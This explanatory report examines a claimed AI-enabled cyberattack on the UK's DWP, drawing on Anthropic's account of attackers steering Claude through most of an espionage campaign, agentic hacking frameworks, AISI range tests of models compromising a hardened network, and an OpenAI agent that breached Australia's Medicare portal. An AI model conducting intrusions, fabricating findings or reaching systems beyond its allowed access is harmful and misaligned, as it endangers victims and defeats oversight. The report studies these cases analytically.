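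Claude mapped the victims' networks, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. It tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack and deciding which data to take. In a shorter summary of the report, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign and that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

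Anthropic estimated that people did 10 to 20% of the work across the whole campaign, but the figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain how it measured work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and a person took five to twenty minutes to approve what to keep. Measured by time, people did about 3 to 5% of the work in these examples. The estimate for the whole campaign may be higher because it includes choosing targets and setting up each attack.

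Anthropic knew the attackers had used AI because they had sent their requests to its own model, Claude. It used the speed of those requests to judge whether Claude had been working alone or helping a person interactively. At the busiest times there were thousands of requests, often several per second, and Anthropic wrote that this tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model". The tempo does show that nobody was typing each request. But "proves" is a little strong, because a conventional program could also send Claude requests in bulk, following a plan that a person had written.

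Anthropic also argued that Claude was analysing the stolen files itself, because it had taken in far more data than it had written out. Anthropic reasoned that Claude would have written more if it had been explaining its findings to a person.

Even with all of these records, Anthropic got the speed wrong at first. Its summary originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, 14 November 2025, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At three requests per second, 5,000 requests take nearly half an hour, whereas the original wording implied they could take a few seconds. Burnham gave no figure for the speed of the DWP attack, so nobody outside government can check for a similar mistake.

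The victims in 2025 would have found the AI much harder to detect. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that human hackers also use, and a scanner sends much the same traffic whether a person or a model starts it. One possible clue was that Claude sometimes made things up, including claims to have found passwords that did not work. If it tried those passwords, the victims' logs would contain some strange failed logins, although people guessing passwords also cause many failed logins.

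### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers who spoke to Ars Technica, The Guardian and other outlets questioned how much AI had changed hacking. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on an online forum that the "threat actors aren't inventing something new here." The researchers who spoke to the outlets agreed that AI could speed up tasks such as analysing logs and working out how a program functions. But in their experience, agents still needed human help to complete attacks with many steps, and did not automate hacking much better than decades-old tools.

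The objection about ability is weaker now, because agents have improved a great deal since then. Even at the time, the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Anthropic had reported that people made the key decisions, and it called Claude's false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also agreed that the attackers had used common tools and developed little that was new. Unlike its critics, it concluded that if a model can combine ordinary tools into a serious attack, less skilled groups may soon be able to do the same. I think this was the more important point, because being able to use many ordinary tools at once makes an attacker a new kind of problem.

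Critics also objected to the lack of technical detail. Security firms usually publish "indicators of compromise" with a report like this, such as the internet addresses the attackers used and digital fingerprints of their files, so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same traces. Anthropic published none, either in its report or in its correction on 14 November. It said it had notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners, so some of them may have received these details privately.

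The complaint was fair, but indicators would have proved less than the critics suggested. A list of addresses could help a company discover that GTG-1002 had broken in, but not whether Claude or a person had chosen each step. To judge that, outsiders would have needed to see some of the requests to Claude and its replies. Anthropic described these in general terms and gave two simplified examples, but did not publish the records.

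Anthropic also did not publish its evidence for blaming a Chinese state group, although it said it had high confidence in that judgement. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the story, since it sells AI for cyber defence and recommended in the same report that security teams try it. But it also admitted that attackers had fooled its own product, which could put customers off.

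Reports based on account records have become more common since the 2025 campaign. Anthropic published another, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026. Malpedia, an online library of research on malicious software, lists 37 of the company's GTG codes under that report, compared with one for the report on the 2025 campaign. Some of the 37 may concern fraud or other misuse rather than hacking. Still, if the DWP's attackers used a commercial model, there is a reasonable chance that its maker has useful records. Burnham did not mention any such records when he described the attack to the committee.

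### What outsiders made of the DWP claim

Early coverage of the DWP attack included very little comment from named specialists on whether AI was involved, and Martin quoted no outside expert. Horne's warnings earlier in November make AI involvement more plausible, but he gave them before the attack, and the agency he runs is investigating it.

Louis Mosley of the data-analysis company Palantir was among those who treated the claim as credible. He said that AI models find weaknesses faster than defenders can catch them, and that defence still works at "analogue speed", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). Palantir called the attack a wake-up call. The company holds more than £600 million in contracts with the NHS, the Ministry of Defence and UK police forces, so it could gain if the government spends more on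 technology. Mosley may well be right about what attackers in general can do with AI, but he offered no separate evidence that these attackers used it.

The sceptical reading came mainly from journalists. KBY Technologies suggested treating the "AI" label as a statement about speed, not as a sign of a new type of attack. This is sensible for an IT team, which has to fix the same flaws whatever the attackers used, but it is less helpful for deciding whether Burnham was right, because an attack can be fast without using AI.

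Nobody quoted in this coverage argued that the attackers had not used AI. Proving they had not would mean ruling out every private use of a chatbot or coding assistant, and even the DWP's complete logs would not be enough. The doubters' strongest argument is that the government has not disclosed enough for anyone else to judge. The 2025 critics had more information to assess, because Anthropic had described how that attack worked and what kind of records it had.

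### Reasons to keep the evidence secret

According to KBY Technologies, McFadden argued that too much detail could help future attackers. This argument is strong for evidence about speed, because attackers who learn exactly which pattern revealed their agent can tell it to wait a random time between commands and work only during office hours. They would lose some speed, but the next victim might take much longer to notice them. They can remove telltale comments from code even more easily.

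An investigation can also fail if its targets find out too much. Someone who learns that police are asking an AI company about their account will probably stop using it, and may destroy records on their own machines. The attackers may still have access to the DWP's network, in which case the department would not want them to know which of their routes it had found. If other departments have the same weakness, describing it before they have fixed it would be reckless.

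In the first few days, investigators may not know enough to tell. Logs from different systems can take weeks to put together, and rapid activity that looks like the work of an AI agent may turn out days later to have come from a well-known scanning tool. Publishing incomplete evidence would make a mistake more likely, and officials who have taken a public position may be slow to change their minds. These are equally reasons for ministers to have been cautious about announcing that the attack used AI.

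None of these arguments requires complete silence. The government could say which agency made the judgement and how likely that agency thought AI use was, which would help attackers very little. It could probably also say whether the judgement rests on speed alone, since Burnham has revealed that speed was one of the clues. If the evidence has to stay secret, the government could let a few independent specialists with security clearance examine it and publish their opinion. The case for secrecy will also weaken once the DWP has closed the attackers' way in and investigators have secured any records they need from AI companies.

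## Is the attack part of a wider rise in AI-enabled attacks?

The DWP attack came during what looks like a steep rise in AI-enabled attacks. The NCSC reported such a rise two days before the DWP noticed the attack, and the European Commission and Canada disclosed similar attacks in the same month. But no government has published evidence connecting the DWP attack to any of the others, and Burnham's figure for the rise is hard to interpret without the numbers it is based on.

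### The November figure

Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC "in November alone" than in the previous six months combined. He spoke on 30 November, so the month's full count may be slightly higher.

The previous six months ran from May to October. If November exceeded their total, it was more than six times their monthly average, and it brought more than half of all such reports since the start of May. This does not mean that reports rose sixfold between October and November. Each of these invented histories only just satisfies Burnham's claim:

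| Invented history | Reports each month, May to October | November | November compared with October |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change until November | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 61 | 6.1 times |
| Doubling every month | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 64 | 2 times |
| Rise starting in September | 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 40 | 101 | About 2.5 times |

The number of reports to expect in 2027 depends heavily on which of these histories is right. If reports kept doubling every month, 64 in November would become 4,096 the following May. A single jump could instead come from one large campaign that soon ends. The bottom row fits the other evidence best, because the NCSC says the rise began in September.

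Burnham did not give the actual numbers, which could be in the tens or the thousands. He also did not say how many attacks of all kinds the NCSC had heard about, so nobody outside government can work out what share involved AI. That share affects how likely it was, before anyone looked at the logs, that the DWP's attackers had used AI. If it rose from 1% to 6%, the great majority of reported attacks would still not involve AI, but a rise from 10% to 60% would mean that an attack in late November more likely than not did.

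He also did not explain how a report is classified as AI-assisted. Victims might say they suspect AI, or NCSC staff might decide after examining the logs. The first method would probably produce a much higher count.

Reporting habits may have changed too. For an attack to enter the figures, somebody has to notice it, suspect AI and tell the NCSC, and all of this became more likely in November. The head of the NCSC gave a widely reported warning about AI on the 3rd, the European Commission disclosed that it had been attacked on the 19th, and the NCSC named the attackers' tools on the 24th. A security team that wrote "automated scanning" in July might well have written "AI agent" by late November. If the number of attacks doubled, victims became one and a half times as likely to report them, and those who did were twice as likely to mention AI, reports of AI-assisted attacks would rise sixfold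 (2 × 1.5 × 2).

One group with a good AI agent can also attack hundreds of organisations, each of which may file its own report. The number of reports could therefore grow quickly even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

These are reasons to doubt the size of the rise more than its existence. NCSC staff, who see the details of incidents, had described a rise before Burnham gave his figure.

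### What the NCSC had seen

On 24 November the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued this in a blog post he wrote with an incident handler and a data scientist. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the post at length.

Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model run hacking tools and decide what to try next. Developers designed it for red teaming, in which security specialists look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems by attacking them with permission. The NCSC said the frameworks were faster and more thorough than people working without them, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run on a large scale. Attackers could use cheap open-weight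 models to run them, or buy access to other models from illegal resellers.

Most of what the NCSC described here is agentic, so Burnham's "AI-assisted" figure probably includes agentic attacks too.

The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the frameworks did nothing a typical attacker could not already do by other means. But an agent could now find in minutes an exposed access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The frameworks are easy to detect because they make a lot of noise on a network, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

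Noisy activity of this kind would fit Burnham's remark about the attack's speed and nature, but so would an attack that used ordinary scanners. The NCSC published its post before the DWP attack, so the post was not describing it.

The NCSC said Artex was the most common framework, and also named Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. Microsoft found hackers linked to China and North Korea using Artex, including the groups it calls Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet (Markovic, 2026, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*). Traces of Artex in the DWP's systems would therefore do little to identify the attackers.

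The date the NCSC gave for the start of the rise is slightly puzzling. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported on 3 November that experts had still seen no increase in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found.

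The increase may have been small until November, and visible only when the NCSC reviewed its past cases. Or the earlier articles may have been about attacks in general. If existing attackers switched to AI tools, AI-enabled attacks would rise without much change in the total. Burnham said the total was also rising, but gave no figure.

### Horne's warning about infrastructure

When he launched the NCSC's annual review on 3 November, Richard Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. Much of his evidence concerned software flaws. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of them in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Installing these fixes promptly protects a machine, but attackers can study each fix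 to learn how to break into machines that do not have it yet.

The NCSC also warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, but accounts differ on how certain it was. The headline of the NCSC's own news release, *Cyber chief*, says the UK is "facing" such attacks within two years. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) says AI malware was "likely" to hit infrastructure by then, while Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* says only that it "could".

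The NCSC was firmer about AI's general effect. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), its chapter in the review, judged AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity, but unlikely to change attackers' basic goals. On the intelligence analysts' scale, "highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80 to 90 per cent.

There is only a weak case that the DWP attack fulfilled the forecast within a month. The UK officially counts government as a critical infrastructure sector, but ministers have not said that the attackers used malware, and the DWP shut down its online services itself.

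### What the newest models can do

On 1 December, the day after Burnham spoke, AISI published new test results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models come from the American company OpenAI. AISI tests such models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months making a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the new simulation's security.

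Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, each with its own accounts and permissions (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on individual computers. Earlier ranges contained a weakness for the models to find, but AISI planted none in this one.

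Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. It had to take control of the research systems by obtaining the password hash of their main administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on many Windows networks an attacker can log in with the hash itself. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
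|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of infrastructure problems. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median cost was roughly $11 an hour, which is below the British minimum wage.

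The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate on this network could be below 100%. If it were 78%, the model would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. Its success rate on other networks is more uncertain, because every run was on the same one.

The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range to hold out for much longer. AISI also said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached "Critical" cyber capability, a threshold OpenAI uses to judge the risks of its models.

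The test was easier than attacking a well-run organisation would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, so the test could not show whether the models would have gone undetected on a real network. The systems lacked security fixes from September onwards. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. This may have mattered because the test was about obtaining a password hash.

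The range also had a misconfigured router, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the results are better evidence of what a model can do once it has some access than of how it would get in from the internet.

Other features of the tests may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", noting that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results.

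### The "step change" statement

The NCSC responded the day AISI published these results. Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency called the results "a significant step up" but said they did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

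It did think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British organisations' networks, particularly those that did not meet basic government security standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable. The NCSC told organisations that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and told them to install fixes on internet-facing systems within hours.

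This statement is mostly about future attacks. The DWP's attackers may have used something much less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, since the attacks the NCSC had been seeing relied on known weaknesses and often on cheap models. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public only about a week before the DWP attack, and the public version had safeguards that AISI had turned off for its test. An attacker might have got around those safeguards, but would not have needed to if the DWP had left an old flaw unpatched.

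The safeguards will offer less protection once open-weight models catch up, because people who download these models can usually remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot cut off their access. Open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months, according to AISI research cited by the NCSC, which expects them to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. If they take that long to match GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested on 10 to 13 November, they would catch up between March and May 2027. Narayan (2026) made a related point in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, saying that openly distributed models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

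### Canada and the European Commission

On the same day as Burnham's announcement, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) reported that Canada had detected unauthorised activity in government networks over several weeks, and that other organisations in Canada and around the world had detected similar incidents. The government said it might take some public websites offline while it installed security patches. The use of patches suggests the attackers were exploiting software flaws for which fixes already existed, as in the attacks the NCSC described.

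Anita Anand, Canada's foreign minister, also confirmed a breach of New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL), the system companies use to apply for export permits. Her department discovered the breach on 25 November, took the system offline and restored it on 28 November. She told officials to contact the affected users on 30 November.

In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026), Anand said that the NEXCOL breach came to light "following the detection of" the wider activity, which appeared to involve AI-enabled tools. She did not say outright that AI-enabled attackers had breached NEXCOL. The same attackers were probably responsible for both, but staff who search a network for one intruder sometimes find a different one.

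The attack on the European Commission began earlier. The Commission detected it on 22 October and temporarily shut down several applications. Most were back by 19 November, when the Commission confirmed what it called "an AI generated cyber campaign". According to Markovic, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reportedly detected the attackers using Artex.

| Case | What officials said about AI | Evidence made public |
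|---|---|---|
| DWP | Attack "enabled using AI tools" | "Speed and nature" of the activity, without details |
| Canadian government networks | Activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools | None |
| NEXCOL | Breach found after the wider activity in Canada | None specific to NEXCOL |
| European Commission | "An AI generated cyber campaign" | Reported detection of Artex |

The Commission's claim about AI is the most firmly worded in the table and the best supported. If CERT-EU did find Artex, it found software that uses a language model to run attacks largely by itself, which is much stronger evidence of AI use than an attack's speed. The Commission also had four weeks between detecting the attack and publicly calling it AI-generated, while Burnham made his claim after four days.

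But officials have disclosed very little about any of these cases. KBY Technologies, citing The Register, noted that none of the three governments had itself named the AI tools the attackers used.

Canada did not link its attack to the British or European ones. The similar attacks on several governments within six weeks could be the work of one group, or of many unrelated groups that had started using the same free software. The second seems at least as likely, given how many different groups already use Artex. To find out, investigators in each country would need to compare details such as the internet addresses the attackers used and the order of their actions. They may already be doing this in private.

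Other warnings in late November suggest the problem extended beyond these three. Italy and Switzerland said autonomous AI-driven attacks were targeting organisations in their critical infrastructure sectors. Markovic also lists a breach at the US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which had to take some systems offline, but reports no sign of AI there, so counting it with the others slightly overstates the pattern.

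### The Medicare breach and Narayan's forecast

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

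No outside attacker was using the agent, so this case is not evidence that criminals or hostile states are using AI more. Similar incidents had already happened. Martin wrote in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

A victim might struggle to tell such an incident from an attack. An agent that has strayed from its task can use the same exposed password as one working for a criminal, and the logs will look much the same. If a British organisation reported a stray agent to the NCSC, the incident could easily be counted as an AI-assisted attack, at least until an AI company came forward. The remedies differ, though, because police can pursue a criminal, while a stray agent is mainly a problem for the company running it, which has to limit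 what the agent can access.

Narayan said in October that a similar event in the UK was likely. The DWP attack would fit his forecast if investigators traced the activity to an agent that was supposed to be doing something else, but not if McFadden was right to call it deliberate and malicious.

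## How well defended were the DWP and other departments?

The government has not said how the attackers got into the DWP's systems, but official documents from the two years before the attack describe many security weaknesses, both at the DWP and across government.

### What the tests found

Until April 2023, the Government Security Group, the Cabinet Office team then responsible for government cyber security, asked departments to rate themselves against minimum standards. From their answers, it estimated that 25% of government organisations met the standards in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) called these data limited and subjective.

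GovAssure, the scheme that replaced this approach, adds independent review. In its first year, to July 2024, 35 departments and agencies assessed 72 systems that they considered critical to their most important services, and reviewers examined 58 of them. The 72 were a small part of what government runs, since the DWP alone has 488 applications.

The results were poor. Departments were weak at keeping track of the machines and software they own (asset management), which they must do to install fixes on all of them. They were also weak at monitoring their networks for intruders and planning how to respond to them. The Government Security Group told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

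Departments' resilience to cyberattacks was "substantially lower" than the Cabinet Office had thought, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. The article covers a 2025 report by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who follow up the National Audit Office's work. The committee found "multiple fundamental control failures". The findings cover departments as a group, so they do not show how the DWP's own systems performed.

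### Old systems and empty posts

A legacy system is an old computer system that is still in use but hard to update. Its maker may have stopped issuing fixes, and few people may understand how it works. The National Audit Office found that departments reported at least 228 of them in March 2024. Departments rated 63 as red, meaning serious problems were likely and would do a lot of damage. They had no fully funded plans to fix 120 of the 228.

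GovAssure excluded legacy systems because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them. The government's best check therefore did not cover the systems most likely to fail it. For these systems, officials had to rely on departments' own descriptions, which were not detailed. Officials did not know, for example, how well departments had isolated their legacy systems from the rest of their networks.

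Old systems are expensive to keep, and the government estimated that they took up nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT spending in 2019. Replacing them is also risky. In a House of Lords exchange in May 2025, included in Westminster Brief's *Improving cyber resilience*, a member asked whether the government should replace some of them as rapidly as possible. The minister accepted all the auditors' recommendations but joked that, having just lived through a new printer system at the Cabinet Office, they would "take a bit of time with the next one". A botched transfer of millions of benefit records could stop payments, just as an attack could.

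Departments were also short of cyber security staff. In 2023-24, one in three cyber security roles in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, and several departments had more than half of their cyber posts empty. Temporary staff made up 70% of specialist security architects, who design how a network's defences fit together. Departments blamed civil service pay and slow recruitment. Some had also cut back their security programmes since January 2023 to pay for other priorities.

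Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said at the time that attacks on key public services were "likely to happen regularly", according to ITPro's *NAO warns that UK government doesn't know how vulnerable its IT systems*. He called the government's response slow.

### The target the government gave up

In January 2022 the government aimed to make its critical functions much harder to attack by 2025 and the whole public sector resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. It set these targets more than a year before GovAssure began to collect reliable data on how far departments were from meeting them.

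Four years later, the UK government dropped the 2030 target. Its *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), published on 6 January, said the target was "not achievable" and cyber risk to the public sector was "critically high". It estimated that 28% of the government's technology was legacy technology. The Record's *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset* called the admission unusually candid.

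The target covered only known methods of attack. When ministers gave up the date, they accepted that some public bodies would still be vulnerable to those methods in 2030.

The plan relies on stronger control from the centre. Responsibility for government cyber security moved from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in June 2025, according to the *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026*. A new Government Cyber Unit there has more than £210 million to set standards, offer shared services and hold departments to account. By comparison, half of the 2019 IT budget, more than £2.3 billion, went mostly on keeping old systems running. Departments have to replace those systems largely from their own budgets.

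Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, saw more urgency than before but doubted that the measures and funding could "actually make a difference" (RUSI, *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan*, 2026).

The attack on the DWP is a weak test of the plan because in November 2026 the government was still putting in place the people who were supposed to fix the problem. The plan's first phase, which includes setting clear targets for departments and building the new unit, runs until April 2027.

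### How the DWP rated itself

The DWP rated its own cyber risk "High", or red, at 31 March 2025, with no change in the trend, according to its *DWP annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025*. Three of its seven other main risks were also red, including fraud and error. Helen Whately, the Shadow Work and Pensions Secretary, has spoken in the Commons about how the DWP rates its cyber risk.

The department said the danger was that someone could exploit "known cyber security flaws/vulnerabilities", causing it to lose data or leaving it unable to provide services. It also said that work on legacy systems was necessary.

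A department that holds data on a third of the population could have good defences and still deserve a red rating. The DWP's explanation of its rating is muddled. It said that its ratings showed the risk left over after its precautions, but that this one had stayed red because of "the inherent risk of cyber-attack". Risk managers normally use "inherent" for the risk before any precautions. So the rating shows that senior officials were worried, but not whether their precautions were working. It was also 20 months old when the attack came.

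### The DWP's old systems

Helen Wylie, the DWP's chief digital and information officer, told a Public Accounts Committee hearing on 29 October 2025 that about 56% of the department's 488 applications had some "tech debt", meaning outdated technology or old shortcuts that will need fixing. That is roughly 273 applications, more than the 228 legacy systems that all departments together had reported 19 months earlier. The DWP was probably using a much broader definition; otherwise, the government-wide count was far too low.

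Wylie said that the debt did not in itself worsen security, because the department had built layers of protection around its systems. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, was more pessimistic in his foreword to the January plan, writing that legacy systems "often cannot be defended by modern cyber security measures".

Both could be right, since a department can restrict access to a system it cannot repair. But benefit systems have to exchange data with each other and with the tax authority, and each connection gives attackers a possible way in. An intruder who has stolen an employee's login may already be past the restrictions. Wylie's claim therefore depends on how well the layers of defence work, and the committee had only the department's own account of that.

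The DWP had a plan to reduce the problem. It scores each system for risk, based on factors such as whether the supplier still supports it and whether anyone with the right skills is available, and adds up the scores. Wylie said the total would fall by 58% by the end of 2028-29. The department was dealing with its 36 most critical services first, and had shortened the remaining programme from five years to three.

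The total can fall even if some systems remain weak. For example, if ten systems each score 10 and the department replaces six of them, the total falls by 60%, but the other four are unchanged. Wylie said the systems left until last would be niche ones, such as the one that handles pension sharing after a divorce. That order makes sense for customers, because few people use those systems, but less so for security if one of them gives an intruder a route to the larger systems.

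In other respects the DWP looked better than the average department. The National Audit Office had criticised departments whose boards had no digital or cyber experts, but the DWP had Wylie on its executive team and a lead non-executive director who had overhauled Lloyds bank's digital systems. The department had run a major security programme since 2021 and employed more specialists than before. It was also expecting the results of an outside review in December 2025, which would be a much better guide to its defences than the red rating.

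### Taking services offline

Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that the government had been "prepared for this scenario". He accepted that shutting down services might look like a failure, but said it showed the department had put its rehearsed plan into action.

This has independent support, because DWP officials had described such a plan to MPs a year before the attack. Sir Peter Schofield, then the department's most senior civil servant, told the Public Accounts Committee that his executive team held tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through an imaginary crisis. Wylie said the department kept copies of its plans outside its own technology, so staff could read them if everything went down. In a crisis, it would put payments first and leave advisory work until later.

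Events in November followed that order, since the department kept paying people while its online services were down. This was a fairly good performance given how badly departments in general had scored on response planning.

But a good response is little evidence of how strong the defences were. Wylie had said the DWP was trying to prevent both loss of data and disruption to services. By shutting down, it accepted disruption to make data loss less likely. If the attackers had already copied records by Thursday night, the shutdown came too late. A department with better-separated systems might have been able to close only the affected part and leave the rest running.

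Other public bodies have fared worse. According to UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), ministers announcing the January plan cited an attack on the Legal Aid Agency that had compromised personal data and disrupted its handling of applications and bills. The British Library was still rebuilding some systems a year after criminals attacked it in October 2023. Most of the DWP's known disruption had lasted about a week by 3 December, though its investigation had barely begun.

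### New threat or old weakness?

Some people concluded from the attack that AI has changed the threat, mainly by leaving defenders less time. Burnham leaned towards this view when he told the committee that "something is changing". Others concluded that neglected basic security matters more, and that talk of AI gives ministers an excuse.

In *AI attacks on government are exploiting weaknesses that should have been eliminated*, the anonymous newsletter The Whip Line (2026) took the second view, bluntly blaming poor practice and old equipment for attacks like the one on the DWP. It offered no evidence of how these attackers got in. Better support comes from the NCSC, which found that the AI-enabled attacks it had seen that autumn used known weaknesses.

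The two views are easier to compare with an example. Take attackers who study a new fix to find the flaw behind it. With invented figures for how long they need, a department is exposed for this many days:

| Time the department takes to install the fix | Attackers need 10 days | Attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 | 1 |
| 14 days | 4 | 13 |
| 1 year | 355 | 364 |

Faster attackers add the most risk for a department that takes two weeks to install security fixes. Such a department is not negligent by the usual standards, since Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security scheme, allows 14 days to fix serious flaws. It could fairly say that AI had changed its situation, but a department that takes a year could not, because it would have been exposed for nearly all of that time anyway. A legacy system whose maker no longer issues fixes is permanently exposed.

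AI also lets attackers examine more targets, and this does affect negligent departments. Suppose an old flaw has a 2% chance of attracting an attacker in any year. If AI leads to ten times as many searches, the chance rises to about 18%. A department that had left the flaw in place for a decade without being attacked would be quite likely to be attacked within a few years. Horne's warning in early November about long-tolerated weaknesses combined the two views in this way.

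So the two explanations are compatible, and they call for many of the same repairs. A complete list of machines, better monitoring and fewer legacy systems would help against any attacker. AI mainly changes how soon those repairs are needed. A plan to cut the DWP's legacy risk by 58% by 2029 may have been sensible when attackers were slow and few, but it looks much less so now that the NCSC wants organisations to fix internet-facing systems within hours.

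The charge that ministers are using AI as an excuse is only partly fair. Burnham did not say that the attack had been impossible to stop, and he ordered reviews of the DWP's and other departments' defences, which he would hardly have needed if AI alone were to blame. But in his two answers about the attack itself, he did not mention legacy systems, staff shortages or the January plan, or say that the government had called its own cyber risk critically high that same year.

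Neither main party is well placed to blame the other. Conservative ministers ran the DWP for 14 years while many of these systems aged, and Labour had been in office for more than two years when the attack happened. McFadden knew about the problem before he took over. In April 2024, while in opposition, he asked the DWP what it had done about its red-rated legacy systems, according to UK Parliament. The Conservative minister Paul Maynard replied that a working group tracked the risks and helped bid for money to reduce them. McFadden also asked when the DWP had first rated each system red. Maynard gave no dates for individual systems and said only that the department had first reported figures to a cross-government scheme in November 2022, according to his answer published by UK Parliament.

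The best explanation for the DWP attack depends on how the attackers got in. If they used a flaw that the department could have fixed months earlier, neglect would be the better explanation, however much AI they used to find it. If the fix was only a day or two old, the attackers' speed would matter more. Neither explanation would fit a stolen password well, because even an up-to-date system may let in someone with the right login details.

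## What did ministers order, and what did they decline to disclose?

Ministers announced three inquiries on 30 November. The first focuses mainly on how the attackers got in. Ministers gave no deadline for any of them, and McFadden would not promise MPs a full account of the attack even after the inquiries had finished.

### McFadden in the Commons

McFadden made his statement to the House of Commons after Burnham's hearing that afternoon. The fullest account of what followed is The Register's, as summarised by KBY Technologies.

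Helen Whately, for the Conservatives, pointed out that the DWP had listed cyber security as a high risk in its annual report. McFadden replied that he had raised the subject internally the week before. This is a weak answer, because that was the week of the attack. If he raised it between Monday and Wednesday, perhaps because of the NCSC's public warning on the Tuesday, the department had almost no time to act. If he raised it on Friday, he was reacting to the attack. He had been in charge of the DWP since September 2025, so what he did about the risk in his first year matters more. He may have said more about this than the short summary includes.

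The Register also reported that the department had moved 1,400 staff to its phone lines, more than twice the 600 reported elsewhere. The higher figure may include staff the department moved over the weekend.

MPs also wanted to know how much they would eventually be told. McFadden would not commit to full disclosure of the attack's scope, its origin, its cost or the number of people affected. He argued that too much detail could help future attackers, but did not rule out publishing some of the information. Promising to publish everything would have been rash four days after the department detected the attack, because he did not yet know all the facts. But he could have promised to publish some of these four things, since they differ a lot in how much they would help an attacker.

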